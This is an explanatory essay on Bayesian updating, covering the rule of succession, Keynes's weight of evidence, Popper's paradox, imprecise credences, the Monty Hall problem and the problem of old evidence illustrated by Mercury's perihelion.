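Either kind of input can be translated into the other. To get 12.3% by Pearl's method, the impression would have to be about 64 times as likely with a positive result as with a negative one, instead of 4 times. The two methods agree without translation when the observation is certain, as *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves in a general setting. The methods are still easy to confuse. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) points out that a formula presented as an approximation of one rule is exactly the other.

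Virtual evidence works much like Field's number for each experience, since only the ratio of 4 to 1 matters. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* uses it for experiences that people can't put into words. Repetition causes the same problem for virtual evidence. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025), which uses the method to combine neural networks' predictions with other patient data, notes that one can add several pieces of virtual evidence about the same variable. If the person in the dark looks again and gets the same impression, adding a second piece of the same strength raises the probability of disease from 3.1% to 7.7%. As with the glimpses of the ball, that is too high if both looks share a source of error.

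## A coin tossed a hundred times

With the three medical tests, the negative result outweighed the two positives. When the evidence on each side is equally strong, a credence can stay the same no matter how much evidence comes in.

Suppose someone finds an odd-looking coin and has no idea of its bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. They spread their credence evenly over all the biases from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If they see k heads in n tosses and update by conditioning, their credence in heads on the next toss is

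(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before any toss and again after 50 heads and 50 tails (51/102). A head on the first toss would raise the credence to 2/3, but a head after those hundred tosses would raise it only to 52/103, or about 0.505.

| Credence in | Before any toss | After 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on the toss after that, if the next is heads | 0.667 | 0.505 |
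| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 0.333 | 0.252 |
| Heads on all of the next ten tosses | 0.091 | 0.0015 |
| A bias between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The credence in heads is the average of the possible biases, weighted by the credence in each, so it stays at 1/2, as in the first row, if high and low biases lose credence equally. Each head multiplies the odds of a bias of 0.6 against a bias of 0.5 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by 0.96, and fifty such pairs multiply them by about 0.13. The odds of a bias of 0.4 against 0.5 fall by the same factor.

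### Why the tosses add up

Evidence accumulates under conditioning because each toss adds a new proposition, as each newspaper's report of the Yankees' win did. The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, so their factors multiply, as they did for independent witnesses.

De Finetti described this without mentioning an unknown bias. A person's credences about tosses are *exchangeable* if they give the same credence to any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads. The coin's finder gives 1/6 to heads then tails, 1/6 to tails then heads, 1/3 to two heads, and 1/3 to two tails. De Finetti proved that if someone's credences about an endless series of tosses are exchangeable, they match those of a person who thinks the tosses are independent given the coin's bias and spreads credence over the possible biases in some way.

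Exchangeability makes a tally of heads and tails a sufficient record, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from the tally. Someone certain that the coin is fair has exchangeable credences, giving 1/4 to each sequence of two tosses, and would still have a credence of 1/2 in heads after seeing a hundred heads in a row. Exchangeability is also a substantial assumption. If the hundred tosses had alternated, ending with tails, most people would expect heads next, but someone with exchangeable credences would have to ignore the pattern.

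Suppose someone images on the outcomes instead, and the nearest worlds always keep the coin's bias and the other tosses fixed. Then no probability moves from one bias to another, for the same reason that Omar's report didn't change the probabilities of the light's possible colors. The person's credence in heads on the next toss therefore stays at 1/2, even after a hundred heads.

### Keynes on weight

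In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called what grows in such cases the *weight* of an argument. In his account, probability depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but in his view it always adds weight. A proposition and its negation have the same weight, because evidence that brings someone nearer to proving one brings them equally near to disproving the other.

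Keynes compares two urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and the other with unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn. He isn't sure the difference in weight matters much in practice. It seems sensible to gather more evidence before acting, but he can find no clear principle for when to stop.

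### Popper's paradox of ideal evidence

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used a similar example to attack the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, reprints the argument. Let *a* be the proposition that some future toss of a penny will land heads, with a prior probability of 1/2. Let *e* be a report that a million other tosses produced 500,000 heads, give or take 20. The probability of *a* given *e* is still 1/2, so *e* appears to be irrelevant to *a*. A person's degree of belief in *a* should then be the same with a million observations as with none. Popper found this startling and called it the "paradox of ideal evidence".

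Keynes already had an answer to the charge of irrelevance. He counted evidence as relevant if part is favorable and part unfavorable, even when the whole leaves the probability unchanged. With a uniform prior, for example, learning only that there were at least 499,980 heads would raise the credence in a to about 0.75. Learning that there were also at least 499,980 tails would bring it back to 1/2.

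The statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage, a leading defender of subjective probability, wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. He might give 1/2 to heads on the next toss whether or not he knew e, but only someone who knew e should give 1/4 to heads on both of the next two tosses. Anyone who gave 1/4 to two heads, 1/8 to three and so on without such evidence would be unable to learn from the tosses. Savage added that this assumes the coin has no tendency to alternate, which Popper's summary of the tosses didn't rule out.

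Jeffrey replied in the same way in 1965. The credence in one toss doesn't reflect the evidence, but other credences do, such as those about longer runs. In the table above, the credence in ten heads in a row falls from 1/11 to about 1/680.

Popper replied to Savage that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with what anyone knows or believes, so science needs an objective theory of probability. He didn't answer the point about two tosses, and he reprinted his argument essentially unchanged in 1959. Stigler concludes that Popper was attacking a "straw Bayesian" who keeps only the average of the distribution over possible biases. Popper was right that the number 1/2 can't also show how much evidence supports it, but a person with that credence has many other credences that can reflect the evidence.

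### Resilience

Skyrms replied to Popper in 1977 with the idea of resilience, which is how little a credence would move under further evidence. He measured it as 1 minus the largest change that any finding in a chosen set could produce. If the finding is the result of one more toss, the finder's credence in heads on a later toss has a resilience of 0.833 before the hundred tosses and 0.995 after them. For ten more tosses, the largest change comes from ten heads or ten tails, and the resilience is 0.583 before and 0.955 after.

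Donskov (2026), in *Doxastic resilience*, likewise holds that evidence supporting an existing credence should leave its level unchanged but make it more resistant to change.

The resilience of a credence always depends on which evidence one considers. Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a particular toss landed heads. This report raises an observer's credence in heads on that toss from 0.5 to 0.8, whether the observer has seen a hundred earlier tosses or none.

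Joyce's 2005 account helps explain the difference. On this account, the weight of evidence shows in how a person's credence is spread over the possible chances. For the coin, the spread, measured by standard deviation, falls from 0.29 before any toss to 0.05 after the hundred. Further tosses affect the credence in heads only by changing the finder's opinion about the bias, so they matter less once that opinion is nearly settled. The witness provides evidence about the toss itself, so its effect on the credence in heads doesn't depend on changing the finder's opinion about the bias.

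This account also covers a coin that will be tossed only once more and then melted down. The finder can still have credences about the coin's chance of landing heads, even though no long series of tosses will follow.

#### Weight without resilience

Someone can have a resilient credence without having any evidence. If a person is certain for no reason that the coin is fair, no number of tosses can change their credence of 1/2 in heads. Whether a resilient credence reflects evidence depends on how the person came to have it.

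Learning more about the coin can also make the finder's credence less resilient. Suppose that, before tossing the coin, the finder learns that it has the same face on both sides, but not which face. Their credence in heads is still 1/2, but a single toss would now move it to 1 or 0. Its resilience under one more toss has fallen from 0.833 to 0.5, and the standard deviation of the possible chances has risen from 0.29 to 0.5.

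Keynes foresaw cases like this. In one of his examples, new evidence rules out some middle values of a quantity, which leaves the remaining possibilities more spread out even though the weight is greater. He thought that in scientific work a narrow spread usually accompanies greater weight, but that the two are different.

Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, instead denies that new evidence always adds weight, using a poker example from Brian Weatherson. Before the game starts, the probability that another player holds a straight flush is 40 in 2,598,960. After watching her face and hearing her voice, an observer has more information but may no longer be able to give a precise probability. Weatherson says the weight has fallen.

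"Weight" seems to have two possible meanings here. It could mean how much relevant evidence a person has, or how far that evidence settles the chances. Resilience is a reasonable guide to the second, at least for people who based their credences on evidence. It is a guide to the first only in cases like ordinary tosses, where more evidence usually settles the chances further.

### Credences without a single number

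Some philosophers think that the coin's finder should never have had a precise credence of 1/2. They represent a person's opinion by a set of credence functions, called an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, where each function is one member's opinion. When the person learns something, they condition every function in the set on it. The person is definitely more confident of one proposition than another only if every committee member is.

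Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* uses three urns of a hundred marbles each to explain the main argument for this, which comes from Joyce. The first urn holds 50 black marbles and 50 white, the second holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third holds marbles of unknown colors. A credence of 1/2 that a marble drawn from the first urn will be black clearly fits the evidence. For the third urn, dividing credence equally between "black" and "not black" gives black 1/2, while dividing it equally among the eleven basic color words of English gives black 1/11. Joyce thinks either number goes far beyond the evidence.

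Imprecise credences can also explain choices that a single credence function can't. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. If their credence in blue is instead the whole range from 0 to 2/3, these people may prefer bets with known odds. Another explanation is that they suspect the person offering the bet has an advantage.

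Imprecise credences also provide a way to measure weight. Henry Kyburg proposed using the width of the credence interval, and Peden defines weight as 1 minus that width. A coin known to be fair then gets a weight of 1, and a coin with a credence interval from 0 to 1 gets a weight of 0.

This measure gives an odd result in one of Joyce's examples. An urn contains coins of unknown biases, but for every coin with a given chance of heads there is another with the same chance of tails. Someone draws a coin at random. Every function in the set gives 1/2 to heads on the first toss, so the weight is 1. If the toss lands heads, the credence in heads on the next toss ranges from 1/2 (if all the coins were fair) to 1 (if each coin had the same face on both sides). If it lands tails, the range is from 0 to 1/2. Either way, the weight falls to 1/2.

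Philosophers call this widening of a credence *dilation*, and many count it against imprecise credences. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories. Peden argues that the standard cases of dilation can't occur in Kyburg's system, which derives probabilities from known frequencies, although conflicting measurements can still widen an interval there.

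#### Belief inertia

The main difficulty is that imprecise credences can make learning impossible. Suppose that the finder's set must include every credence function compatible with the evidence. Before any toss, the set includes a function equivalent to starting with the uniform prior and then seeing a million heads in a row. After 50 heads and 50 tails, that function still gives heads a probability of 0.99995. Its mirror image gives tails the same probability, and for longer series of tosses there are always functions that need even more evidence to change. So the finder's credence in heads covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 both before and after the tosses.

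Joyce accepts this result, known as belief inertia, for a coin of unknown bias. Vallinder argues that it can't be confined to such examples. If evidence alone determines which functions belong in the set, someone with very little evidence has to include almost all of them, and new evidence will leave nearly all their beliefs unchanged.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences doesn't have this problem. For the coin, one can avoid it by limiting how stubborn the functions may be. Suppose each function gives heads the credence

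(k + 2t) / (n + 2)

where t is its starting credence in heads and can be anything between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where t = 1/2. The range is then from 0 to 1 before any toss and from 0.490 to 0.510 after 50 heads and 50 tails, so the extra evidence shows in the width.

But this gives every starting opinion the same influence as two tosses. If it had the influence of twenty, the final range would be from 0.417 to 0.583, and the finder knows nothing about the coin that would settle which number to use. Vallinder thinks the solution is to accept that the initial set is partly a matter of personal choice, which removes much of the advantage over precise credences. Some advantage remains in the coin example, because someone who starts with the uniform prior has to choose a value for t as well.

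## The Monty Hall problem

The strength of evidence can depend on how someone learned it. The person who found the coin saw every toss. If a friend had watched instead and mentioned only the heads, a report of 50 heads would have been much weaker evidence. The best-known example is a puzzle about Monty Hall, the host of an American game show. Steve Selvin posed it in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant's magazine column made it famous in 1990. Most people get it wrong at first, reportedly including the mathematician Paul Erdős.

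There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and asks whether she would like to switch to door 2. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that the usual wording leaves out some of the rules. Most people who discuss the puzzle assume these:

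- The car is equally likely to be behind each door.
- The host always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick, always shows a goat, and always offers the switch.
- If the contestant has picked the car, he chooses between the other two doors at random.

### Two answers from conditioning

If the contestant conditions on the proposition that the car is not behind door 3, her credences in door 1 and door 2 each become (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. Most people give this answer and conclude that switching makes no difference.

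But she has also seen the host open door 3 when he might have opened door 2. To condition on that, she needs possible worlds that specify what the host does as well as where the car is.

| Car | Host opens | Before | Given "the car is not behind door 3" | Given "the host opened door 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | door 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Door 1 | door 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | door 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
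| Door 3 | door 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Her credence is now 1/3 in door 1 and 2/3 in door 2, so she should switch. The two doors started out equally probable, but the host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2 and only 50% likely to if it was behind door 1. Seeing him open door 3 therefore has a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of door 2, which changes the odds from even to 2 to 1.

The table also shows why the answer of 1/2 is wrong. That answer leaves the contestant with a credence of 1/4 that the host opened door 2, though she can see that he didn't. The same reasoning would also have raised her credence in door 1 to 1/2 if he *had* opened door 2. She would then know in advance that her credence would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door he opened, so her present credence could not be an average of the possible later ones.

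### Hosts with other habits

Fallis and Lewis advise asking how likely the evidence is on each hypothesis. That likelihood depends on the host's habits, even when the contestant sees the same goat behind the same door.

| What the host does | Chance of a goat shown at door 3 if the car is behind door 1 | Same chance if it is behind door 2 | Credence in door 1 | Credence in door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
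| Follows the standard rules | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens door 2 whenever he can | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, even if it has the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the host must always show a goat behind a door she didn't pick, only one number is missing: the probability q that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. Her credence in door 1 should then be

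(1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

This is never more than 1/2, so switching never lowers her chance of winning, even if she doesn't know q. She does need to know that he had to open a door, because if he opens one only when she has picked the car, switching is sure to lose.

### When the bare proposition is enough

Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" gives the right answer for two of these hosts, the one who opens door 3 whenever he can and the one who opens a door at random. Each is equally likely to show a goat behind door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2.

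Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study the general condition, which statisticians call *coarsening at random*. The probability of learning A must be the same in every world where A is true, leaving aside worlds with probability zero. To see why this is enough, write the credence in such a world w after learning A as

P(w | learned A) = P(w) × P(learned A | w) / P(learned A)

If P(learned A | w) is the same number c in every world w where A is true, and nobody learns A when it is false, then P(learned A) is c × P(A). For each of those worlds, P(w | learned A) is therefore (c × P(w)) / (c × P(A)). The c cancels and leaves P(w)/P(A), which is ordinary conditioning on A. So a person doesn't have to know how likely she was to learn A, only that this likelihood was the same in every world where A is true.

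If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, the condition holds when he opens door 3 but not when he opens door 2. When he opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, but conditioning on "the car is not behind door 2" would give door 3 a probability of only 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when there are just two possible messages, the condition can hold for both only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. Under the standard rules, "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true only when the car is behind door 1, which has probability 1/3. Therefore, no habit of the host's could make the simple method right for both doors.

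They also prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two of the possible messages can be true together. This was the case for the cat's owner if she was bound to learn either that the cat was indoors or that it was outdoors. When messages overlap, conditioning on the bare proposition can still be safe if someone chooses the question without regard to the answer. The host who opens a door at random in effect picks the question "Is the car behind door 3?" by chance and then shows the true answer.

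#### Shafer on protocols

Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning on a proposition is legitimate only if there is a *protocol*, which specifies in advance what a person might learn and under what conditions. His *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) illustrates this with an older puzzle that has the same structure as the Monty Hall problem. Art knows that the prison will execute one of three inmates: himself, Bob or Carl. A guard may not tell Art whether he will die, but names one of the others who will be released. If Art conditions on "Carl will be released", his credence that he will die rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob. Shafer warns that people who condition on whatever they are told can be manipulated by those who choose what to tell them.

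The usual reply is that Art should condition on the fact that the guard said it as well as on what the guard said, as the insurance assessor did with her witnesses. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, which draws on Shafer's article, makes the same point that someone who is told a proposition also learns that they were told this proposition rather than another they might have learned.

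Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, answers that this reply already assumes a protocol. Art can condition on the guard's words only if he has credences about what the guard would say in each case. A person also can't expect to condition on every proposition. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order have 8 possible outcomes and 256 propositions about those outcomes. Only 15 of these propositions, counting the starting point and the 8 complete outcomes, could be exactly what someone has learned so far. Shafer thinks people often can't supply a probability model of everything they might learn, and that leaving this requirement unstated hides the problem. For example, Art may have no idea which name the guard would give if Art himself were going to die.

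Shafer is less strict in his earlier article. He allows that conditioning without a protocol can be persuasive if there is no systematic bias in the choice of information. The guard's choice is biased because the two prisoners he leaves under threat always include Art. Shafer admits that the only obvious way to make "no systematic bias" precise is to specify how the information is chosen, which would supply the missing protocol. But Grünwald and Halpern's condition requires less than a full protocol, since the person doesn't need to know c. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) looks for rules to use when the condition fails and the selection process is unknown.

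### Imaging on the bare proposition

If the contestant images on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each keep their probability of 1/3, and the result depends on where imaging moves door 3's 1/3.

| Where door 3's probability goes | Credence in door 1 | Credence in door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All to door 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All to door 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Half to each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to *Rationality, the Bayesian standpoint, and the Monty-Hall problem* (2015), Charles Cross used imaging to move all of door 3's probability to door 2 in a 2000 article, while Didier Dubois and Henri Prade had earlier divided it between doors 1 and 2. Cross's choice treats the two worlds where the contestant picked wrongly as closer to each other than to the world where she picked the car.

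One could also defend moving all of door 3's probability to door 1. If the car is behind door 3, the host opens door 2. The smallest change that moves the car might be one where the host still opens door 2, and then the car has to be behind door 1. That would favor staying with door 1.

#### The right number for the right reason?

Cross's choice gives the correct 1/3 and 2/3, but it would give the same numbers for a host who opened door 2 or 3 at random, when the right answer is 1/2. Fallis and Lewis criticize popular explanations of the puzzle for a similar mistake. In these explanations, the opened door's 1/3 must be reassigned, and it all goes to door 2 because the host could have opened that door but not door 1. But the random host could also have opened door 2 and not door 1. Fallis and Lewis describe such arguments with Terence Horgan's phrase "the right answer for a wrong reason".

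Unequal starting credences cause trouble even with the standard host. Suppose the contestant begins with 1/4 for door 1, 1/2 for door 2 and 1/4 for door 3. Imaging in Cross's way gives door 1 a credence of 1/4. Conditioning on the host's action gives

(1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5

She could adjust the judgments of nearness to suit the host and her starting credences, but this doesn't always work. If the host opens door 2 whenever he can and she sees him open door 3, her credence in door 1 should fall to zero. But imaging in its usual form can't lower it, because the car isn't behind door 3 in the world where it's behind door 1, so that world keeps its probability.

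Nothing moves the car, so the puzzle also lacks the feature that made imaging attractive for the book on the floor. Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating: A Psychologically Basic Situation of Probability Revision*, suggest that people answer 1/2 because they treat the host's action as a change, as if he had removed a door and started a new game with two. They tested this with a ball dropped through one of three tubes. When each tube led to its own box and the experimenter uncovered an empty one, only 1 of 24 participants gave the correct 1/3 for the chosen tube. Another version had only two boxes, one under each outer tube, and the chosen middle tube branched so that the ball could fall into either. In this version, 19 of the 24 gave 1/3.

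The result fits the explanation, but the branching tube may have helped in a simpler way, by letting people see that a ball from the middle tube would have reached the still-covered box only half the time. Conditioning on the bare proposition leaves out this fact.

#### What Cross's theorem adds

Cross used the puzzle to illustrate his theorem that imaging on A always matches a generalized conditioning on something that entails A. Under the standard rules, "the host opened door 3" entails "the car is not behind door 3". Conditioning on "the host opened door 3" gives the same credences about the car as imaging on "the car is not behind door 3", if imaging moves door 3's probability to door 2.

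The other two transfers are also equivalent to conditioning on some message. Moving everything to door 1, for example, matches conditioning on a message that rules out door 3 and is twice as likely if the car is behind door 1 as if it is behind door 2. *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* notes that the result extends to any revision method that meets certain minimal requirements, so it doesn't favor imaging in particular. The result guarantees that conditioning on some stronger proposition would produce the imaged credences, but not that the contestant has learned that proposition. If she has, she can condition on it directly and doesn't need to decide which doors are near each other.

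### Hearing about door 3 again

Suppose the host has opened door 3 and now adds, "As you can see, the car isn't behind door 3." If he would say this whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, the Bayes factor is 1 and the contestant's credence in door 1 stays at 1/3. Imaging again on the bare proposition that the car isn't behind door 3 also changes nothing, because door 3 has no probability left to move.

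People sometimes revise their probabilities after a message that tells them nothing new. In another of Baratgin and Politzer's experiments, 24 students chose one of three tubes, knowing that exactly one held a ball. The experimenter then told them that at least one of the other two tubes was empty, which had to be true. Eleven of the students raised their probability for the chosen tube from 1/3 to 1/2. Baratgin and Politzer attribute this to people expecting messages to be relevant. When the experimenter then opened an empty tube, all 24 answered 1/2, and most of the eleven said they had kept their answer because they had learned nothing new.

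Repeated evidence can change the contestant's credence if it involves a new choice. Suppose the host closes door 3 and again chooses a door to open under the same rules, with the car in the same place, tossing a fresh coin if he is free to choose. He opens door 3 again. He was certain to do this if the car is behind door 2, but had only a 50% chance of doing it if the car is behind door 1, so the odds of door 2 against door 1 double again, from 2 to 4. The contestant's credence in door 1 falls from 1/3 to 1/5, then to 1/9 if he opens door 3 a third time, and after ten openings it is 1/1025. She has been certain since the first opening that the car is not behind door 3, but the later openings are evidence about the host's choices, and through them about the car. If he reopens door 3 out of habit, without choosing again, her credence stays at 1/3.

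A second source can also change the contestant's credence, depending on which source comes first. Suppose she asks an honest stagehand whether the car is behind door 3 before the host opens a door. The stagehand would answer "no" whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so conditioning on just the fact that the car is not behind door 3 gives the right result, and her credence in door 1 rises to 1/2. When the host then opens door 3, she already knows there is a goat behind it, but her credence in door 1 falls to 1/3 because he might have opened door 2 if the car were behind door 1. If the host opens door 3 first, her credence in door 1 is 1/3, and the stagehand's answer doesn't change it.

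## Mercury's orbit and evidence already known

The stagehand's answer changed nothing for a contestant who had already seen the goat behind door 3. But in science, a fact everyone already knows can be among the best evidence for a new theory.

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. The excess is about 43 arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree each) a century. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived 43 arcseconds from his new general theory of relativity, while the astronomers' figure at the time was 45, give or take 5. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, writes that nearly all physicists, then and now, have regarded the Mercury result as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests. But Einstein had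 known about the anomaly since at least 1907, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022).

### Glymour's argument

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour used this case in a chapter called "Why I Am Not a Bayesian". Let T be general relativity and E the fact about Mercury. By 1915 physicists were certain of E, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E | T) = 1 as well, and Bayes' theorem gives

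P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

Conditioning on E therefore leaves the credence in T unchanged, so E seems unable to support T. Glymour thought this absurd. Copernicus and Newton had also argued for their theories from observations that were already well known.

The calculation is the same as when the cat's owner learned a second time that the cat was indoors. Imaging on E also changes nothing, because E already has probability 1, which leaves no probability to move.

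Denying that anyone is ever quite certain of an observation "does not remove the problem's sting", as Christensen puts it in a passage quoted in *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008). Jeffrey proves that conditioning on E can't change any credence by more than 1 − P(E). If a physicist is 99% sure of E and gives T, which implies E, a credence of 0.1, conditioning on E raises her credence in T only to 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101.

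### Why confidence rose, and why the orbit is still evidence

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds two problems here. The first is historical. A theory of belief change should explain how Einstein's confidence in his theory rose in 1915. The second is about evidence in general. Physicists who have taken Mercury's orbit into account still call it evidence for relativity, even though it no longer raises their confidence.

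The second problem also comes up in arguments from our own existence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) discusses the claim that our existence can't be evidence for anything, because we already know we exist and must give it probability 1 on every hypothesis. The paper responds with examples from the philosopher Cory Juhl. Our existence is plainly evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. Reflecting that we exist doesn't make us doubt that hypothesis more, but only because we had already ruled it out.

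### Learning that the theory implies the fact

Garber's answer to the historical problem is that Einstein learned something new in 1915, namely that T implies E.

Bayesian theory normally leaves no room for learning this. A logical truth holds in every possible world, so its probability should have been 1 all along. Nor can we represent the discovery as a rise in P(E | T), which is already 1 if E is certain. Garber therefore uses worlds that include only the distinctions relevant to the inquiry, and treats "T implies E" as a proposition that is true in some of them and false in others. He requires that anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" also be certain of E. In his numerical example, E is certain and the other credences are:

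| | T implies E | T doesn't imply E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in T starts at 0.4. Conditioning on "T implies E" raises it to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

This shows that the credence can rise, but not that it should. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3, and the bottom row were 0.3 and 0.3, the same discovery would lower the credence in T from 0.4 to 0.25. Jeffrey describes a case where a fall would make sense. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value for the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, we should suspect that the theory is inconsistent and so implies everything.

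Jeffrey suggests that Newton's position was different because Newton expected his theory to imply the truth about the tides before he knew the details. With help from several colleagues, Jeffrey proved that implying the truth about a subject supports a theory under two conditions. The person judging the theory must not already be sure that it implies nothing false about the subject, and learning that it implies *something* about the subject must not make them more doubtful of it. The philosopher Jan Sprenger objects to a condition like the second, arguing that precise predictions make a theory more worth investigating but not more likely to be true. The objection matters less for Einstein, who could expect a theory of gravity to give some figure for Mercury's orbit.

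#### A calculation that could have failed

A small example shows why the discovery should have raised his confidence. Suppose a physicist gives T a credence of 0.1 and knows that it implies some definite figure for Mercury, but hasn't worked it out. She considers 30 figures equally likely. If T is true, it must imply the figure that astronomers have observed (we can ignore errors of measurement). If T is false, she gives a match a probability of 1/30. When the calculation does match, her credence in T becomes

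0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/30) ≈ 0.77

If she had done the calculation before hearing from the astronomers, she would also have ended at 0.77. In either order, her credence stays at 0.1 after the first piece of information and rises after the second.

In the example, the observation and the implication support T only in combination, which helps with Howson's main objection to Garber. Einstein and other physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed the theory, whereas on Garber's account a fact of logic did. Howson finds it bizarre that a purely mathematical truth could confirm a theory of physics. He adds that what raises confidence in a theory need not support it, since a drug could also make someone more confident of relativity. But if the two support T jointly, the orbit can be evidence for the theory, as Howson holds, even if the calculation is what changed Einstein's mind in 1915, as Garber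 holds.

Howson also objects that Garber's credences are coherent only if we ignore what the propositions mean. A bookmaker who had done the calculation could sell the physicist a bet against "T implies E" that she was bound to lose. This is a real weakness, but any account of people who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs will have a similar one. Garber thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

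Glymour agreed that what matters is discovering how the theory and the evidence are connected. He thought this made credences a side issue, and that the interesting question is which kinds of connection make evidence relevant.

#### Theories built to fit

If Einstein had designed his theory to give 43 arcseconds, he would have learned nothing from the match. The physicist in the example would have been certain of the match in advance, whether or not T was true. Howson says Einstein didn't use Mercury's orbit in constructing the theory. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, cite scholars who think he did take it into account.

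Mortera and Thompson illustrate the difference with a murder case. The defendant says the killer was Samoan, in a city where about 1% of people are Pacific Islanders, and a DNA report from the scene fits his story. In their model, a guilty defendant would certainly tell this story if he knew about the report, but would tell it only 5% of the time if he didn't. An innocent defendant who had seen a Samoan killer would tell it either way. Given the report, the story's Bayes factor in favor of a Samoan killer over the defendant is therefore 1/0.05 = 20 if the defendant didn't know about the report, and 1 if he did.

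### Explaining the fact better than rival theories

Implication may be too strict a requirement, since a theory can explain a fact without implying it. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "T implies E" with "T adequately explains E", and added a second proposition, "T's best rival adequately explains E". Each proposition can be true or false, which gives four cases. They assumed, roughly, that T is more credible in each case where it explains E than in each case where it doesn't, though one of these comparisons may be a tie. An average of T's credibility over the two cases where it explains E must then be higher than an average over the other two, so learning that T explains E raises the credence in T.

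Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, point out an unwelcome possibility. The following numbers, which are not theirs, satisfy all the assumptions:

| What explains E | Credence in this case | Credence in T, given this case |
|---|---|---|
| Both T and its rival | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Only T | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Only the rival | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall credence in T is 0.5. Learning that T explains E raises it to 0.575, but learning that *only* T explains E lowers it to 0.4, which is perverse. Eva and Hartmann show that this can't happen if T is equally credible whether both theories explain E or neither does.

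They then propose a simpler account. Let A be the proposition that T is the only available hypothesis that accounts for E. Le Verrier had suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury, and Hugo von Seeliger had suggested a ring of matter around the Sun, but by 1915 neither was a serious competitor. Einstein's derivation made physicists more confident of A, and by Jeffrey's rule this also raised their credence in T. If the credence in T is 0.6 given A and 0.05 given not-A, then raising the credence in A from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the credence in T from 0.105 to 0.545.

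The account fits the judgment that Mercury's orbit would have supported relativity less if there had been another good explanation. *Old Evidence in the Development of Quantum Theory* reaches a related conclusion from a historical case: old evidence gives a different degree of support when it is anomalous.

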